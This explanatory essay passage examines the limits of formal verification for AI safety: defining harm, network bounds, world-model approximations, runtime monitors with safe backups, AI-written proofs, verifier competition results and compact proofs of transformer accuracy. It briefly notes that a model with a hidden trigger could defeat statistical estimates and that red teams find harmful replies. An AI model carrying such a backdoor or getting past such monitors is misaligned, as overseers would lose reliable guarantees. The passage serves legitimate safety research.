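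**Nobody has a formal definition of harm.** Kezins and colleagues make this point about language, where changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one. Their substitute, a box around known toxic examples, fits badly. Supporters can fairly reply that many useful systems have a narrow job and don't need a general definition. A proof that an insulin pump never exceeds a certain dose, or that a drone stays out of a certain airspace, needs only a precise statement of that limit. But a general assistant can do harm in ways that nobody has listed, and a specification that forbade everything doubtful would forbid most of what people use it for. AI can help write specifications, but nearly half of those in Ma and colleagues' trial failed an audit.

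**The bounds become too loose for large networks.** The lines around each ReLU leave a small gap, and the gaps add up from layer to layer until the final bound is useless. The usual response is to leave the large model unverified and check its output. A language model could design a small controller or write a program, and a verifier would check it before anyone used it. ConVer, a tool in which a language model proposes contracts for C programs, already works this way. This approach is convincing when the output is small and has a clear purpose. It doesn't help when the output is advice to a person, because the effect depends on what the person does with it.

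In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, and that most serious threats from AI involve parts of the physical world too complex to model accurately. Even the competition's drone problem replaces the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them, so a proof holds for the approximation rather than the equations.

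One response is to include the errors in the model. The tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to do this for controllers by treating disturbances as extra inputs. Suppose V falls by 10% at each step in still air and a gust can add at most v to it. If V starts at or below 1, it stays there as long as v is no more than 0.1, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 = 1. The proof then covers every pattern of gusts within that limit. A gust that adds 0.2 could push V to 1.1, outside the proven region.

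Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues also want monitors that compare the world model with what happens and switch to a safe backup if the two don't match. For a drone, the backup might be to land. It is much less clear what the backup would be for a system whose advice people have already followed, or how a monitor would detect the mismatch in time.

### What AI-written proofs change

In 2026, AI systems wrote machine-checked proofs of results that mathematicians had sought for decades. A proof checker is a fairly small program that tests every step, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof. AI-written proofs remove one practical objection to guaranteed safe AI, which is that experts could never write enough proofs by hand.

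It could also improve the verifiers. Most people who use one have to trust its verdict, which can be wrong, as NeuralSAT's 94 incorrect results show. Ladner and colleagues list requiring a checkable proof with every "verified" answer as a long-term goal. The need for such proofs will grow as AI writes more of the tools. The developers of Vibecheck, the runner-up in the competition, "vibe-coded" it, meaning that they had an AI write the code. It solved 3,108 problems, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and had no results counted as incorrect, though some wrong proofs may have gone unnoticed. A checkable proof for each answer would let users confirm the result without having to trust the tool or whoever wrote it.

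The proof checker confirms only that a conclusion follows from its premises. A better prover can't correct flight equations that omit the wind, or a specification that omits 47% of the box. It also can't prove a false claim. Red teams have found harmful replies from most of the models they have attacked seriously, so "this model never gives a harmful reply" is usually false, whatever the exact definition of harm.

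We also don't know how far skill at mathematics carries over to proofs about trained networks. A famous theorem can usually be stated in a few lines, and its proof draws on ideas developed over centuries, whereas a claim about a language model includes billions of weights that nobody designed. An AI may be able to find the reason a network behaves well and turn it into a proof if that reason can be stated briefly. But if the good behavior depends on a vast number of small coincidences, even the shortest proof may take almost as much work as trying every input.

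### Proofs about average performance

It may be easier to prove that a network is right on at least a certain share of inputs drawn from a stated source than to prove that it is right on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves such lower bounds on accuracy for 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers, each from 0 to 63, there are 64^4 possible lists, or about 16.8 million. A computer can find the exact accuracy by trying them all, but this would be infeasible for a larger network.

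The team looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks work. Roughly, the network gives more attention to larger numbers and copies the one that gets the most. A proof can use the parts of the network that do this and limit how much everything else could interfere. They wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the length of the proofs with the accuracy they could guarantee. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and usually guaranteed lower accuracy. The guarantee was stronger when the explanation matched the network more faithfully.

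The main obstacle was the leftover part of the weights, which followed no pattern. Each leftover term has a small effect, but a proof must allow for all of them shifting a score in the same direction. If 100 leftover terms can each shift the score by 0.01, the proof must allow for a total shift of 1. If the shifts were independent and equally likely to raise or lower the score, the total shift would typically be only about 0.1.

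Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, have proposed using that smaller figure when there is no known reason for the errors to line up. *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the approach. Its estimates lack the certainty of a proof but might still be useful for large networks. The risk is that the errors do line up for a reason nobody has found, as they might in a model with a hidden trigger.

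Proofs about individual inputs can also be combined into an average. For one image classifier in the competition, Ladner and colleagues report results from running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures. The claim for each picture was that the network labels it correctly and keeps that label if no colour value changes by more than 2/255.

| Result | Share of pictures |
|---|---|
| Proved | 66.0% |
| Refuted, because the original picture already gets the wrong label | 16.5% |
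| Refuted, because a small change produces the wrong label | 10.9% |
| Unresolved after 1,000 seconds | 6.6% |

The classifier therefore withstands every such change on between 66.0% and 72.6% of these pictures. Each proof covers all the small changes to one picture, but using the average to estimate the rate on new pictures is ordinary sampling and requires the same assumptions as with any fixed test set.

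A proof of a model's average accuracy offers little protection against an attacker, who needs to find only one input that the model gets wrong. A proof that one of the small transformers is right on 95% of lists would still allow about 839,000 wrong answers.
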